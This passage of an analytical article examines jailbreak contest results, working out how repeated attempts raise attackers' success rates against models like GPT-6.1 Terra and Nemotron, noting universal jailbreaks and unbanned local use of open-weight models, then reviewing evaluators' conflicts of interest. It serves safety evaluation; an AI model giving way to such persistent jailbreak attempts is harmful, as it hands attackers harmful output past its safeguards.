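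Attackers can try more than once, which raises their chance of success above either of these rates. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%, on GPT-6.1 Terra and 1 − 0.886¹⁰, or about 70%, on Nemotron.

| Attempts | GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% each) | Contest average (2.8% each) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4% each) |
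|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker is 38 times as likely to break Nemotron as Terra with one attempt, about 24 times as likely with ten, and only about four times as likely with 100. Any published ratio should therefore include the number of attempts. On these assumptions, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Nemotron after six attempts and Terra after 231.

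Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, partly because some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. If, in an extreme case, 11.4% of requests always worked on Nemotron and the rest never did, repeating each request ten times would leave the success rate at 11.4% instead of raising it to 70%. CAISI's hijacking tests showed a milder version of this, in which some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

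Attackers also differed in their results, but the totals don't show how much of this was due to skill and how much to persistence. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants (26%) broke any model, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Contestants overall made about 1,260 attempts each on average. If everyone had made that many, with a 2.8% chance of success each time, almost nobody would have failed to break a model. But effort probably varied a great deal, and people who gave up after 11 attempts would have had a 73% chance of no successes, even if they were as skilled as everyone else.

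Attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse some successes, which makes repeated attempts more dangerous than the formula suggests. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal when it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Someone who finds one has a much higher than 0.3% chance of succeeding on the next request in that area. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

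Gray Swan counts each message from a contestant as an attempt, so an attack that takes five messages to succeed counts as five attempts and one success. The success rate per complete attack would be higher than the rate per message.

Outside a contest, a closed model's developer may ban an attacker's account before the hundredth attempt, but someone running Nemotron at home can keep trying. The practical difference between the models may therefore be larger than the contest rates imply, at least for persistent attackers who can't easily open new accounts.

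The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put skilled attackers' success rate a year earlier at roughly half when they had ten attempts. That corresponds to about 6.7% per attempt under the same formula, but it came from different tests, so it doesn't show whether models have improved since.

### Money and independence

Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but the developers it scores are also potential customers for its private evaluations. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, though this evidently didn't stop it from publishing the November contest results, in which Nvidia's Nemotron came last. Gray Swan is also connected to OpenAI through Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models came first in both the contest and the cheating test. There is no sign that the connection affected the scores, but it is a good reason for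 another group to repeat the tests.

On 2 December, Gray Swan added hijacking results to the tracker for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Because the model carries Gray Swan's name, the entry warrants the same caution as a developer's test of its own model.

Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and industry partners identified the harms that the index covers first. Both companies release open-weight models, so they helped define a test that may be used to evaluate their own products. The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns, which leaves a company less room to steer the choice in its favour. Gray Swan is also a partner, so the two trackers launched on 1 December aren't entirely independent of each other.

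Outsiders can check the trackers' work to different degrees. Other researchers can rerun the established benchmarks that Concordia AI used. Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to reuse but keeps its questions private, so outsiders can recalculate an average but can't repeat the test. The questions aren't fully private, because Gray Swan has to send them to a service the developer controls when it tests a proprietary model. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without showing its developer the questions.
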